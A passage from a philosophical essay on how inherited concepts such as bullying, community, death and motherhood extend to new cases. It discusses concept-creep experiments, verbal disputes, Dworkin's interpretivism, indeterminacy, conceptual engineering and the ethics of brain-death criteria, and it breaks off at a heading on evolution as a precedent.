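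She thinks the real issue is how a community divides its attention and resources. This fits the British case well. Euronews reported that critics of the inquiry asked whether the police should spend limited time on the metaverse while in-person rapes were increasing. Someone could raise this objection whatever they thought the word "rape" meant.

### Blue dots and unethical experiments

A concept can also widen without anyone deciding to widen it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share fell in stages from 50 per cent to 6 per cent after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group was calling dots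 blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments had hardly changed.

The shift occurred mainly in the middle of the range, and judgments of the bluest and most purple dots changed little. It occurred even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer. In another version, they asked some participants to be consistent and offered some of those a chance to win $10 for doing so. On the researchers' statistical measure, the shift was 22.0 with no special instructions, 27.8 with the request alone and 15.3 with the request and the prize. Adding the prize to the request reduced the shift by about 45 per cent but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, the concept of blue narrowed.

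The researchers got the same result with more complex concepts. In one experiment, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening, while the share of threatening faces fell from 50 to 6 per cent. In another, 84 students played members of an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 proposals for experiments. The share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent. As these became rare, students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching.

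Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) repeated the design in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, asking 138 German students to judge whether briefly described behaviours were signs of mental illness. The students' concept of mental illness again widened, but the effect was small, and the researchers calculated that their study had only about a 65 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

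The direction of the shift depends on whether people learn of their mistakes. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, told participants after each answer whether it was right, based on an arbitrary line between blue and purple. As blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue with this feedback, whereas without it they called more dots blue, as in the original study. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who began with feedback did not widen the concept even after the feedback stopped. Radiologists often get such feedback when they learn later whether a shadow was a tumour, but an ethics committee has no comparable way to learn that a proposal it judged unethical was not.

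One explanation is that we judge a thing partly by its rank among the things we have seen recently. Albrecht and Spektor report in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that Levari later found the effect shrank or disappeared if the rare category also came to include more extreme examples. They doubt that the effect is universal, because it seems to occur when people judge the size of women's bodies but not men's. The effect may also involve more than the choice of a label. In experiments described in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, changing how often each colour appeared also changed how similar the colours looked.

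Explaining Haslam's examples in this way would require evidence that bullying had become rarer before the concept widened. Teachers might, for instance, start to notice insults if children hit one another less. The laboratory effect, however, appeared within a single session among students. It also concerns only vertical creep, because every dot lay on a scale that participants could see from the start. The experiment did not test whether people would extend a concept to a different kind of thing.

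Levari and colleagues accept that there is no objectively correct answer to whether an ambiguous dot is blue. If so, a participant's early and later cutoffs for "blue" may both be acceptable ways to make the word precise. Her mistake was to change the cutoff while trying to keep it the same.

### Does a community need a place?

LambdaMOO's administrators had announced a few months before the attack that they would only carry out decisions made by the community as a whole. Nobody had settled who counted as the community or how it could make decisions. Within a day of legba's request, as many as 50 players had called for Mr Bungle's deletion, but about a dozen opposed it. Some thirty people met to discuss it without reaching a decision. One administrator then deleted the character on his own authority. Pavel Curtis, LambdaMOO's main designer, responded by setting up petitions and binding votes.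 Dibbell wrote in The Village Voice that the affair forced the players to become the community that many of them already believed they were.

The users shared no place outside the database. In 1955 the sociologist George Hillery collected 94 definitions of "community" and found that 69 of them included social interaction, common ties and a shared area. So most experts then thought place was a normal part of community, but not all did. In 1887 Ferdinand Tönnies had already distinguished a community of mind from communities of blood and place. Religious minorities scattered across several countries had also long thought of themselves as one people, and maintained that identity through letters, marriages and trade. The older concept of community does not seem to have required a shared place.

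A community without repeated contact is harder to imagine. Dibbell noticed that new players often treated LambdaMOO as a playpen, and began to care about their reputation only once they had a fixed character that others would meet again. The punishment was so weak because a player could lose that character and return as a stranger, which someone expelled from a medieval village could not do. Mr Bungle's player soon came back as Dr Jest by getting another internet account.

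Some online groups provide mutual aid. When Mats Steen, a young Norwegian with a muscle-wasting disease, died in 2014, his parents discovered that he had spent years advising and comforting other players of *World of Warcraft*. Several of them travelled from abroad to his funeral. Tim Althoff, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Dan Jurafsky studied a forum where people ask strangers to buy them a pizza, and found that about a quarter of the requests succeeded. The givers were generous, but they had no duty to give, whereas a villager who refused to help fight a neighbour's fire would have failed in a duty. In 2020 many British neighbours used WhatsApp and Facebook to organise shopping for people who could not leave home because of Covid-19, but these groups still depended on their members living close together.

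The anthropologist Robin Dunbar has argued that the size of a community matters too. In the 1990s he compared primates' brains with the size of their groups and estimated that a person can maintain about 150 relationships. In 2016 he reported surveys of more than 3,000 British adults, who had on average about 155 Facebook friends in one sample and 183 in the other. They said they could turn to only about four of them in a crisis, so social media had apparently not given them more close relationships. The estimate of 150 is doubtful, however, because Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind repeated the calculation in 2021 with other statistical methods and got ranges as wide as 4 to 520.

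Even if Dunbar is right, his number limits only how many people one person can know well, and a community can be larger than that. A medieval town of 5,000 was a community although no one in it knew everybody, and LambdaMOO was much smaller. We can more easily say what "community" covers if we treat it as a cluster concept, as Chiong does with life. A group without a shared place can still be a community if its members meet often and help one another, but a group with none of these features would be hard to call one.

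### Covered, filled or changed?

When people start to apply an old word to a new kind of case, the old concept may already have covered the case, it may have left the case undecided until people settled it, or the concept may have changed. We cannot tell which happened from present usage alone, because the word now covers the case under all three explanations. The table lists the evidence that would distinguish them.

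| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The concept already covered the case | Earlier speakers applied the word to older cases that lacked the same feature |
| People filled a gap | Earlier speakers had never met that combination of features, and the first verdicts depended on what people compared it with |
| The concept changed | Earlier speakers knew of such cases and refused to apply the word, and later speakers apply it without having learned anything new about them |

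The condition about learning is necessary because people can revise their verdicts without changing the concept. If psychologists began to call neglect "abuse" because they discovered it damages children as much as beatings do, they may have been applying the same concept with better information. Researchers could test for change directly by asking students to judge the same twenty descriptions of playground behaviour every year for forty years. This would be a slow version of Levari's experiment and would also show whether the students' factual beliefs had changed.

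Kitsik sets aside the question of what harassment or violence "really" is, because she thinks metaphysics gives no guidance on how to find out. But old records can help show what earlier speakers would have counted as either. A boy who sends a weaker classmate threats every night fits the psychologists' 1970s definition of bullying exactly, since it did not say how a bully had to deliver his threats. If he instead posts one humiliating photograph of her and 5,000 people share it, it is unclear whether the bullying was "repeated", because he acted once but she suffered the act many times. Psychologists who count this as bullying are filling a gap in the definition. Those who also count a single unkind remark in a corridor have changed the definition, because such remarks were familiar in the 1970s and the requirement of repetition excluded them.

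The virtual assaults divide in a similar way. Harm done by words already counted as harm in 1897. The meaning of "touch" probably leaves open whether a man touches a woman when he makes her vest press against her. Calling an attack without any contact "sexual assault" would change the legal category, because legislators knew about obscene letters and phone calls when they required touching. Legislators could still have good reasons to change it deliberately.

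Some uses of "community" stretch the word further than others. The players who went to Mats Steen's funeral were a community by any standard that Tönnies would have recognised. Facebook also calls its users, about three billion people, a community. Most of them will never exchange a word, and they have no duties to one another beyond the company's rules. People in 1887 knew of large groups of strangers who used the same service, such as the post, and did not call them communities.

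## When a concept leaves a case open, how should the case be decided?

Little depends on whether Facebook's users are a community, so we can leave the question open. But surgeons, judges and rabbis usually have to decide the cases they face. If the inherited concept doesn't settle a case, they can set the concept aside and ask directly what to do, look for the answer that best justifies existing practice, accept that there is no right answer and make a choice, or change the concept.

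### Setting the word aside

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers describes a test for whether people disagree about anything more than a word. He calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some expression means. The test is to forbid the expression and see whether they can still state part of their disagreement. Two people arguing over whether the man at the foot of the stairs is a murder victim will still disagree about whether his brother pushed him if we forbid the word "murder". But astronomers arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to argue about if we forbid the word "planet".

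A dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between some people and real between others. Lizza says that a brain-dead patient is dead and Nair-Collins says that she is alive, but they agree about the state of her organs. Chalmers recommends replacing a disputed word with two new ones. We could use "dead₁" for a body that can no longer keep its internal balance and "dead₂" for a human being whose mind has gone for good. Lizza and Nair-Collins could then agree that the patient is dead₂ but not dead₁, which would leave the moral question of which condition permits surgeons to take her heart.

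Jahi McMath's family may have had a different kind of dispute with her hospital. *The conceptual injustice of the brain death standard* (Choi, 2024) quotes a magazine report that her mother could not understand how Jahi could be dead when her skin was warm and she sometimes moved. If her mother thought that Jahi might recover, or that her soul was still present, she and the doctors would still have disagreed even if they had stopped using the word "dead".

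Where the dispute is verbal, it seems sensible to go straight to the moral question. Choi cites an argument by Robert Truog and Franklin Miller that a patient's consent, not her death, makes it right to take her organs. Doctors already turn off ventilators for patients who everyone agrees are alive, so they are used to making grave decisions without first declaring a death. Choi therefore wants an exception to the *dead-donor rule*, which forbids surgeons to remove vital organs from anyone not declared dead. The exception would let permanently unconscious patients donate while legally alive, if they or their families had agreed.

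The same approach works for many questions about mothers. A doctor who asks about inherited disease needs to know who supplied the egg, a midwife needs to know who gave birth, and a school needs to know who is raising the child. None of them has to decide which woman is *the* mother. Alabama's legislators did the same when they protected fertility clinics from lawsuits without saying whether an embryo is a child.

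Setting a disputed word aside does not work for someone who has to apply a rule that contains it. Chalmers accepts that verbal questions can matter a great deal in law, contracts and promises. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a surgeon in 1968 who took the heart of a hopelessly unconscious patient risked breaking the law against homicide. If he had been tried, he could not have asked the judge to ignore the word "dead" and consider whether he had acted well. A legislature could have changed the law for later cases, but a rabbi who believes that God gave the law cannot change it. If Jewish status passes through the mother, the rabbi has to know who the mother is.

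Moral rules can also contain the word "dead." Marquis thinks killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, so he can ask whether a ventilated patient has such a future without asking whether she is alive. Other people think killing the innocent is wrong and that no deeper principle explains why. They cannot set the word aside, because killing someone means causing her death. When Truog and Miller say that consent matters more than death, they are disagreeing with these people about morality, so their view is not a neutral way to avoid deciding whether the patient is dead.

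The words we use instead may also be open. If we ask whether taking the organs would harm the patient, it is unclear whether anything can harm a body that will never again feel or want anything. If we ask whether she has irreversibly lost consciousness, we have to say whether "irreversibly" means that nobody could restore it or only that nobody will. If we ask whether the man in the virtual reality attack touched his victim, rather than whether he assaulted her, we still have to decide whether making her vest press against her counts as touching her.

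Chalmers would repeat the test on each new word, but we may eventually run out of simpler words. He calls this vocabulary exhaustion. In a language whose only moral word was "good", people could disagree about whether something was good but have no other way to state their disagreement. If we forbid "dead", "harm" and "person", we may be left asking "May the surgeons do this?" with no simpler way to put it. We would then need to know whether that question has an answer.

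### Dworkin's right answers

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected Hart's view that judges have to choose how to decide a case when a rule doesn't settle it. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he compares a judge to a novelist who has to add a chapter to a book that other people began. Her chapter must fit what they wrote, and if several continuations would fit, she should choose the one that makes the best novel. Dworkin thought a judge should likewise look for principles that fit most of the earlier law, and then choose the ones that justify it best. He thought that an imaginary judge with unlimited time and learning, whom he called Hercules, would almost always find one answer better than the rest.

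Ronald Dworkin's favourite case was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. New York's statute on wills did not bar murderers from inheriting, but the court refused to let him inherit because of a general legal principle that people may not profit from their own wrongs.

Dworkin also replied to the argument that unclear words leave the law without an answer. He imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid, and a contract signed on a Sunday. Even if there is no fact about whether the contract is sacrilegious, there may be a principle that courts should enforce contracts unless a statute clearly forbids them, in which case the contract is valid. The same reasoning applies to the man and the haptic vest. English courts traditionally interpret criminal statutes in favour of the accused when the wording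 is doubtful, so he may have a right to an acquittal even if "touch" leaves his case open. Acquitting him for that reason would not settle whether he touched her.

Interpretation works well if a rule has one obvious purpose. The appeal court in *Garner v Burr* could see that a rule about tyres was there to protect roads, so it could decide whether the rule covered a chicken coop on iron wheels. Interpretation works less well in *Johnson v. Calvert*. Every earlier case fitted both the principle that the woman who gives birth is the mother and the principle that the genetic mother is, so fit could not decide between them. The judges had to ask which principle gave the best justification for the law of parentage. The majority thought that the adults' intentions mattered most, and Justice Kennard thought that the child's interests did. Hercules might know which of them was right, but he would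 know it from his skill in moral philosophy, with little help from the earlier law.

Dworkin would say that we are too quick to conclude that there is no right answer. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he distinguishes being uncertain from believing that a question is indeterminate. A judge who cannot make up her mind is uncertain, but if she says that neither woman has the better claim, she is taking a substantive position and needs an argument for it. He is right that we should not infer that a question is open merely because it is difficult. But Dworkin's method is for finding the best decision now. Even if there was a uniquely best decision about the Calverts' baby, the word "mother" need not have already applied to only one of the women.

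An interpreter can sometimes show that people have misdescribed their own disagreement. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin argued that most opponents of abortion do not really believe that an embryo is a person with rights. Many of them would allow abortion after a rape, which would be hard to justify if the embryo were a person. He thought both sides regard human life as sacred and disagree about what respect for it requires. This view would explain why the couples in Mobile could agree to have spare embryos destroyed and still grieve for the ones they lost. Dworkin's view would not have helped the Alabama judges much, since the statute they had to interpret was about a "minor child" and did not mention respect for life.

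### If the moral question has no answer either

Russ Shafer-Landau argued in "Vagueness, Borderline Cases and Moral Realism" (1995) that even someone who believes in objective moral truths should expect some moral questions to have no answer, because many moral words are vague and have borderline cases. On this view, two people may disagree about whether a remark was cruel because there is no fact for either of them to be right about. It can still be a fact that torture is cruel, and they can both be right about that.

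In "Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness" (2016), Miriam Schoenfield argues that robust moral realists, who believe that moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks or says, must hold that the moral facts themselves are vague if they accept that there are borderline cases. Suppose, as many people believe, that it is permissible to destroy an embryo on the day after fertilisation but not to kill a fetus on the day before birth. It is hard to believe that permission ends on one particular day. We might explain this by saying that nobody has decided exactly what "permissible" means. Schoenfield thinks that robust realists cannot give this explanation, because they do not believe that we could make an act permissible by using the word slightly differently.

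If Schoenfield is right, more careful definitions will not remove the problem. British law allows most abortions only up to 24 weeks, and there may be no moral difference at that point, however exactly Parliament defines a week. The law still needs a limit, and Parliament can give good reasons for setting one somewhere in the middle of pregnancy without claiming that 24 weeks is morally special.

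Both philosophers are discussing vagueness, where the doubtful cases lie along a scale. The Israeli girl born after the clinic's mistake raises a different problem. Her attachment to the couple who raised her had to be weighed against the other couple's loss of a child they had wanted. Perhaps nothing determines how much weight each should have, just as nobody had weighed quiet in Hart's park against a child's pleasure in a toy car. But we would need an argument for this, as Dworkin says, and the difficulty of the case is not enough.

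J. Robert G. Williams (not the Bernard Williams who wrote about duplication) has a theory of what to do when there is no fact of the matter. In "Decision-Making under Indeterminacy" (2014), he discusses people who act in their own interest when it is indeterminate whether they will survive. Clara's case can illustrate his view. Suppose the scan will destroy her tonight, a single copy will wake tomorrow, and there is no fact about whether the copy will be Clara. She cares only about herself. This evening, she can give up something worth *c* to her so that the copy gets something worth 100.

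If there were a fact and Clara did not know it, she could use a probability. If *p* is her probability that the copy will be her, she should make the sacrifice when

100*p* > *c*.

With *p* = ½, Clara should give up anything worth less than 50. Williams thinks that if the question is indeterminate, she must settle it arbitrarily rather than compromise at 50. If she decides to treat the copy as herself, she should give up anything worth less than 100, and if she decides not to, she should give up nothing. She must also stick to her choice. She cannot refuse to save money for the copy because it will be someone else, and then an hour later buy it a comfortable simulated house on the ground that she will be living there.

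On Halperin's account, Auerbach and Elyashiv treated motherhood after egg donation as a case of doubt in Jewish law, so the child may not marry close relatives of either woman. That precaution is sensible if one of the women is the mother and we do not know which. If there is no fact about which woman is the mother, there is no mistake to guard against, and on Williams's theory the child could consistently treat one woman as the mother. But we rarely know that a question is indeterminate rather than just very hard, and anyone who thinks there might be a hidden answer still has a reason to be cautious.

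Williams's theory is easier to accept for Clara than for a hospital. She is entitled to choose arbitrarily about her own future, but a family whose daughter is on a ventilator deserves a better reason than the committee's need to pick something. His demand for consistency still applies to hospitals. If two patients are in the same condition, the hospital should not call one dead and the other alive because surgeons want only the first patient's kidneys.

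### Engineering the concept

People can also change the concept so that it no longer leaves the case open. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster et al., 2023) describes conceptual engineering as the study of whether, when, why and how we ought to do this. It covers how to assess existing concepts, create new ones and get people to use them. The table shows four ways to alter the concepts of death and motherhood.

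| Change | Death | Mother |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpen | Count ventilated patients without brain function as dead | Where egg and pregnancy come from different women, count the one who gave birth |
| Split | Use one line for taking organs and another for burial | Distinguish the genetic, birth and legal mother |
| Revise | Count vegetative patients who breathe unaided as dead | Deny that a woman who never wanted a child is the mother of the one she bears |
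| Replace | Write organ donation rules in terms of permanent unconsciousness and inability to breathe | Remove "mother" from statutes and list who has which duties to a child |

The entries under "sharpen" assume that the old concepts left these cases open, and the first entry under "revise" assumes that Chiong is right about the vegetative patient.

The argument for splitting a concept is that it may be used for too many purposes. Bioethics Today's *'Death' is Like 'Health'* says that people expect a single theory of health to explain its biological, moral, political and experiential aspects. It endorses the philosopher Barnes's argument that no theory can do all this, and suggests that the same is true of death. Even Lizza, who defends brain death, thinks that choosing a definition of death involves moral, social and cultural considerations as well as biology, and that this supports a more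 pluralistic legal definition.

A standard objection to conceptual engineering is that it changes the subject. In the mid-twentieth century, Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing vague everyday concepts with exact scientific ones, as when physicists replaced "warm" with a measured temperature. P. F. Strawson objected that this does not solve philosophical problems about the old concepts. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. Likewise, if a mother asks whether her daughter is dead and the doctor answers with a new definition of death, she may feel that the doctor has not answered her question.

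The objection is much stronger against revising a concept than against sharpening it. If the old concept of death left the ventilated patient undecided, a definition that counts her as dead is consistent with what people meant. But a definition that counts a patient who breathes without a ventilator as dead contradicts what they meant, at least on Chiong's view, so its supporters need to give a reason to keep using the same word.

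Many conceptual engineers say that we are still talking about the same subject if the new concept does the job of the old one. The concept of temperature, for example, helps us predict what will burn our hands, as "warm" did, and does it better. Marchiori and Scharp (2024), in *What is conceptual disruption?*, report that this appeal to function is popular but controversial. Herman Cappelen, who opposes it, has suggested that the only function all uses of "salmon" share may be to talk about salmon, which would not help someone who wanted to change what "salmon" means. Others, such as Jorem, say only that a concept's functions are whatever people use it for.

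On Jorem's modest account, the word "death" has many functions. We use it to decide when to mourn, bury, inherit, remarry, stop treatment and take organs. The whole-brain criterion works well for taking organs, because surgeons can remove them while blood is still flowing, but it works badly for mourning if the family sees a warm body that appears to be breathing. We therefore have to decide which functions matter most before we can use continuity of function to show that the criterion is a legitimate successor to the old concept.

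*Needs of the mind* (Queloz 2026) argues that we should start by asking what concepts we need now, rather than relying only on their old functions. We may need to preserve an old function or serve a new one. A need for a concept depends on what people care about, what they can do and their circumstances. For example, port officials in the fourteenth century cared about stopping plague, as health officials cared about stopping Covid-19, but only the modern officials needed an exact concept of a "close contact", because only they could trace individuals. A concept may also have served some people at the expense of others, who have no reason to want its function preserved. Present need is a better standard for unprecedented cases, though it does not answer Strawson. If we need something entirely new, it would often be more honest to give it a new name.

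### How technology disrupts concepts

Which of these changes makes sense depends on what has gone wrong. Hopster and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a technology can disrupt our concepts. There is a *gap* if we have no concept for something new. When doctors take a baby out of an artificial womb, we may hesitate to call this a birth, because a birth involves two living beings and this involves only one. There is an *overlap* if more than one concept seems to apply and we are not sure which to use, as when a ventilated patient without brain function seems both dead and alive. There is a *misalignment* if we apply a concept without difficulty but the result conflicts with our values. Hopster and colleagues think social media may have caused a misalignment by giving non-citizens the same access as citizens to the debates that shape a country's politics. We may no longer want to equate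 the people who take part in these debates with the people who govern themselves.

Hopster and colleagues admit that people can describe the same case in different ways, and that leaving a concept indeterminate is sometimes useful because people can then interpret it to suit the context. That is a reason not to define "mother" or "community" for every purpose at once. They also note that many disruptions affect groups of related concepts. A new definition of "mother" can force us to reconsider "father", "parent" and "birth".

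Marchiori and Scharp prefer the term *conflicts* to "overlaps", because two concepts can often apply to one thing harmlessly, as "brown" and "dog" do to every brown dog. They explain conflicts through *constitutive principles*, which people who have a concept normally take for granted. If someone denies that dogs are animals, we have some reason to suspect that she means something else by "dog". Such principles can still be false, as physicists discovered about the traditional concept of time. On this account, the Californian court found a conflict within a single concept, because its three principles about mothers could not all be true of the Calverts' baby. People need a new concept to fill a gap, but to resolve a conflict they must give up one of their principles or say when it applies.

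They add that a gap need not cause uncertainty. When astronomers found planet-like objects orbiting other stars, nobody doubted that these were outside the existing definition of a planet, so they coined the word "exoplanet". In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel ask why some technologies cause bitter arguments while others change our habits almost unnoticed. They argue that a technology is disruptive when people become unsure which values apply, or how, and this private uncertainty grows into a public dispute. One of their cases is the home pregnancy test in the late 1970s, which saved women a visit to the doctor but also raised questions about when a couple should begin to think of themselves as parents.

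This account explains why surgeons and families can want different things from a definition of death. The professionals who have to act may be the first to feel the uncertainty, and a rule that removes it for them can create new uncertainty for others. Even the prospect of a technology can be disruptive, so people can start arguing about what they would owe Clara's copy before it wakes up.

### Does a new concept guide anyone?

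In *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, Halsband (2025) argues that people often overstate what conceptual engineering can achieve. The concept of brain death was supposed to help doctors and relatives who did not know how to treat ventilated patients. Halsband argues that an engineered concept can restore guidance only if it engages with the moral considerations people rely on when deciding how to act. Calling the patient "brain-dead" does not explain to a nurse why she may turn off the ventilator unless she already accepts that whatever made turning it off wrong no longer applies.

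Halsband's remedy is reflective equilibrium, a method in which we adjust our principles and our judgments about cases until they fit together. *Re-engineering contested concepts* argues that we can use the same method to improve concepts and justify principles at once. We might start with the principle that surgeons must not kill donors, the judgment that it is wrong to bury someone who is breathing, and a definition of death as the loss of all brain functions. We then learn that the hypothalamus still works in many donors. To restore consistency, we could narrow the definition to the functions that matter, allow some living patients to donate, or stop taking organs from these donors. Each option has a moral drawback, which the method requires us to state but a committee that just announces a definition can avoid mentioning.

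Halsband's view fits the evidence about families. Most people in the Ohio survey knew the term "brain death" but did not believe it meant legal death. The concept has guided hospitals, however. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* calls it indispensable to the moral justification for disconnecting patients and taking their organs. *Reengineering the Concept of Emergency Care* says that the new definition did not follow a discovery but still reshaped statutes, transplant practice and doctors' bedside procedures. Its explanation is that a revised concept begins to guide action only when funding, services, measurement and communication support it.

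These two works show that institutions can make a concept effective, but not that the people who follow it have been given a good reason to follow it. A surgeon can learn the tests for brain death and apply them correctly for thirty years without ever considering why the functions they test are the ones that matter. Halsband's claim is therefore more convincing as a claim about whether people can see the point of the guidance than as a claim that the concept guided nobody.

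### Choi's charge of injustice

Choi, of Brown University's medical school, goes further and argues that a uniform standard of brain death wrongs the families who reject it. The Harvard committee gave two reasons for the standard, the burden of care and the need for organs, and neither is evidence that the patients are dead. Yet when Jahi McMath's family asked for a feeding tube, a hospital official refused because it would add to the "illusion that she is not dead". Choi calls this *structural gaslighting*. Families assume that doctors' medical expertise covers the question of what death is, so those who resist come to believe that they are denying a scientific finding.

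Choi calls brain death a *conceptual fiction*, something we treat as true because it is useful. He compares it to legal blindness, which covers people who can still see a little, so that they can get support and do not drive. He proposes letting patients, or their families if the patients left no instructions, choose among plausible criteria for death. Doctors would discuss the choice in advance, as they already discuss resuscitation. For patients with no relatives and no known views, the circulatory criterion would apply. A hospital might then spend some days or weeks treating a patient who would have considered herself dead, but Choi thinks it would be worse to use the brain-death criterion and risk ending treatment for one who would have considered herself alive.

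Choi expects critics to say that hospitals would run out of beds and organs. He replies that New Jersey already allows religious exemptions and has neither overflowing intensive care units nor unusually few donors. Brain death accounts for only about 2 per cent of deaths in the United States, and most patients kept on ventilators after the diagnosis suffer circulatory collapse within days or weeks. He also cites surveys in which most people said they would donate their organs in an irreversible coma even if the removal killed them. This is reasonable evidence that hospitals could manage a limited right to opt out, but weaker evidence about his full proposal, because New Jersey's exemption covers only religious objections and families have to ask for it.

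One of his arguments against the current standard is mistaken. He notes that doctors may underestimate the consciousness of up to 40 per cent of patients with disorders of consciousness. Most of these patients are in vegetative or minimally conscious states and breathe without help, so the figure does not measure how often doctors misdiagnose brain death.

Calling it a fiction to treat a patient as dead also assumes that she is really alive. But Chiong, whom Choi himself cites, holds that the old concept left her case open. If so, calling her dead makes the concept more precise, as the law does when it sets the start of adulthood at eighteen. Nobody discovered that adulthood begins at eighteen, but we do not usually call that a fiction, or think that the state wrongs a mature seventeen-year-old by refusing to let her choose her own age of majority.

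It seems wrong to tell the girl that scientists have proved she is a child. Choi's argument is strongest on this kind of misrepresentation, and doctors could stop misleading families without giving them a choice of criteria. A doctor could say that the patient's brain has permanently stopped working, that the law treats this as death, and that some thoughtful people disagree with the law.

The case for also allowing a choice depends on how much one family's choice affects everybody else. Keeping a ventilator running for another week at the family's expense affects others very little. But if somebody attacked the patient and the parents prefer the circulatory criterion, the prosecutor may have to wait years to charge the attacker with murder. A widow's pension or a brother's inheritance could also depend on the choice. Choi trusts safeguards on surrogate decisions to deal with relatives who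 choose a date of death for their own benefit. It might be simpler to let families refuse the withdrawal of treatment while the law keeps one date of death for everyone else's purposes. That would be a form of splitting, but it would not satisfy a mother who objects to the death certificate itself.

### Who may settle the meaning?

Doctors are the right people to say whether a patient's brain has stopped working and whether it could recover, but their training does not give them the same authority to say whether the permanent loss of brain function is death. Similarly, a biologist knows more than a judge about how embryos develop, but seven judges in Alabama who accepted all the biology still had to decide what "child" meant in a statute.

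Judges have authority because the parties need a ruling, but this also makes them poorly placed to design a concept. They hear one dispute at a time, from people with an interest in the outcome, and the first dispute can shape later law. A legislature can consider several kinds of case together, though it can also avoid the hard question, as Alabama's did.

A legislature's need for votes also affects the result. Clinton (2025) argues in *Defining Death Anew* that the drafters of the Uniform Determination of Death Act sacrificed conceptual clarity to make it broadly acceptable. Americans who disagreed about what death was could all accept a statute with two standards and no explanation of how they were connected. The law was widely adopted, but it left later doctors and judges without a principle to apply to a patient whose hypothalamus still works. Clinton thinks the clearer statute that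 Bernat and his collaborators proposed in the 1980s shows how a legislature could reduce the confusion. That statute might have won fewer votes, however, because people would have understood what it committed them to.

Relying only on reasons that all citizens could accept, which John Rawls called public reasons, is appealing in a society with many religions, but such reasons may sometimes be too sparse to yield any acceptable answer. *Death and consensus liberalism* discusses this problem. A shortage of kidneys is a public reason, unlike a belief about when the soul leaves the body. Public reasons can establish that a criterion for death must be testable and that doctors must not bury people who might wake up, but they do not obviously settle whether a permanently unconscious body is a dead human being. If they do not, the state has to adopt a rule that some citizens have no reason of their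 own to accept, which gives it a reason to make exceptions where this would cause few problems.

The answer also depends on whose concept it is. A rabbinical court can decide who counts as a mother in Jewish law, for people who accept that law, without deciding who may register a birth in California. Problems arise when one body claims to decide for everyone who uses the word, as when a colonial court imposes its own translation of the local word for "kin".

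### Better and worse choices

Even if nothing requires a particular answer, an answer that reverses a clear case is worse than one that doesn't, unless someone openly defends the reversal. If a hospital adopted the higher-brain criterion for every purpose, it would have to explain why an undertaker could collect a patient who was still breathing. Supporters of the criterion may have an explanation, but they should not present the change as a clarification.

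People deciding a case should also ask whether they would have reached the same answer if they had considered a different case first. A judge inclined to recognise Clara's copy as Clara, because a widower and his children want her back, should imagine a copy of a living woman emptying that woman's bank account. If treating the copy as the original seems absurd in that case, the judge may have been responding to the family's grief rather than to anything about identity.

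The decision should suit the reason why the rule uses the concept. Queloz suggests three questions about any concept we supposedly need: whether the conditions that create the need exist, whether the concept meets the need well, and whether we endorse the concern behind it on reflection. The Harvard committee's criterion passes the first test, because ventilators had created patients whom doctors could not classify by the old signs of death. It was imperfect on the second, because doctors' tests do not show that every function of the brain has stopped. Choi and the committee disagree about the third. Many people would endorse saving lives with donated organs as a reason for letting someone donate, but fewer would endorse it as a reason for calling her dead.

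Whether a mistake can be corrected later also matters. A hospital that keeps a patient on a ventilator can still turn it off next month, but it cannot undo the removal of her heart. A court can give a child's second mother the right to visit her and extend that right if the visits go well, but it cannot easily undo ten years of separation. This favours the cautious answer when nobody is sure whether the question is indeterminate or just hard. It does not always favour delay, because a patient who needs a transplant may die while the doctors wait.

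Finally, people should know the rule before it applies to them. When a court fills a gap after the event, the losing side has broken a rule, or lost a child, under a standard nobody could have looked up. The clinic in Mobile could not have known in 2020 that an Alabama court would count its embryos as minor children. Legislators can avoid this by making rules for future cases, and clinics can help by asking everyone involved to state their intentions before transferring an embryo. Anna Johnson and Crispina Calvert signed a contract, but neither could have known whether a court would take it into account.

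## Can human values have generalised faithfully if the concepts were open?

Courts, hospitals and families have now decided many cases that their inherited concepts may have left open. We can still ask whether those decisions preserved the old values. A value or concept generalises faithfully if people extend it to new circumstances as its earlier content required. This definition is hard to apply to open cases, because the earlier content did not require any particular decision in them.

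### The no-fact argument

1. People generalise a concept faithfully to a new case only if they treat the case as the concept's earlier content required, and unfaithfully only if they treat it in a way that this content ruled out.
2. Where a concept was open, its earlier content neither required nor ruled out either answer.
3. The concepts of mother, death and person were open over some modern cases.
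4. So over those cases people have generalised these concepts neither faithfully nor unfaithfully.

A man going on holiday asks his daughter to feed the cat, and while he is away a hedgehog moves into the garden. His instructions do not cover the hedgehog, so she neither follows nor disobeys them by feeding it or leaving it unfed. She may still act well or badly, since the hedgehog may be hungry.

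The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a step. Whether the third step is true depends on the case. It is false for death if brain failure was always an implicit criterion, as Bernat and his colleagues thought, and false for motherhood if supplying the egg was always what made someone the mother.

A temporal externalist would reject the second step, because they hold that later use helps determine what the earlier concept required. But on this view, if later speakers had settled on the opposite answer, the earlier concept would have required that answer instead. This makes faithfulness too easy to be worth claiming, since a society would be faithful in every open case, whatever it decided, as long as it kept to its decision.

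If the argument is sound, it is equally a problem for people who say egg donation betrayed the traditional idea of motherhood and for people who say egg donation preserved that idea.

### Evolution as a precedent

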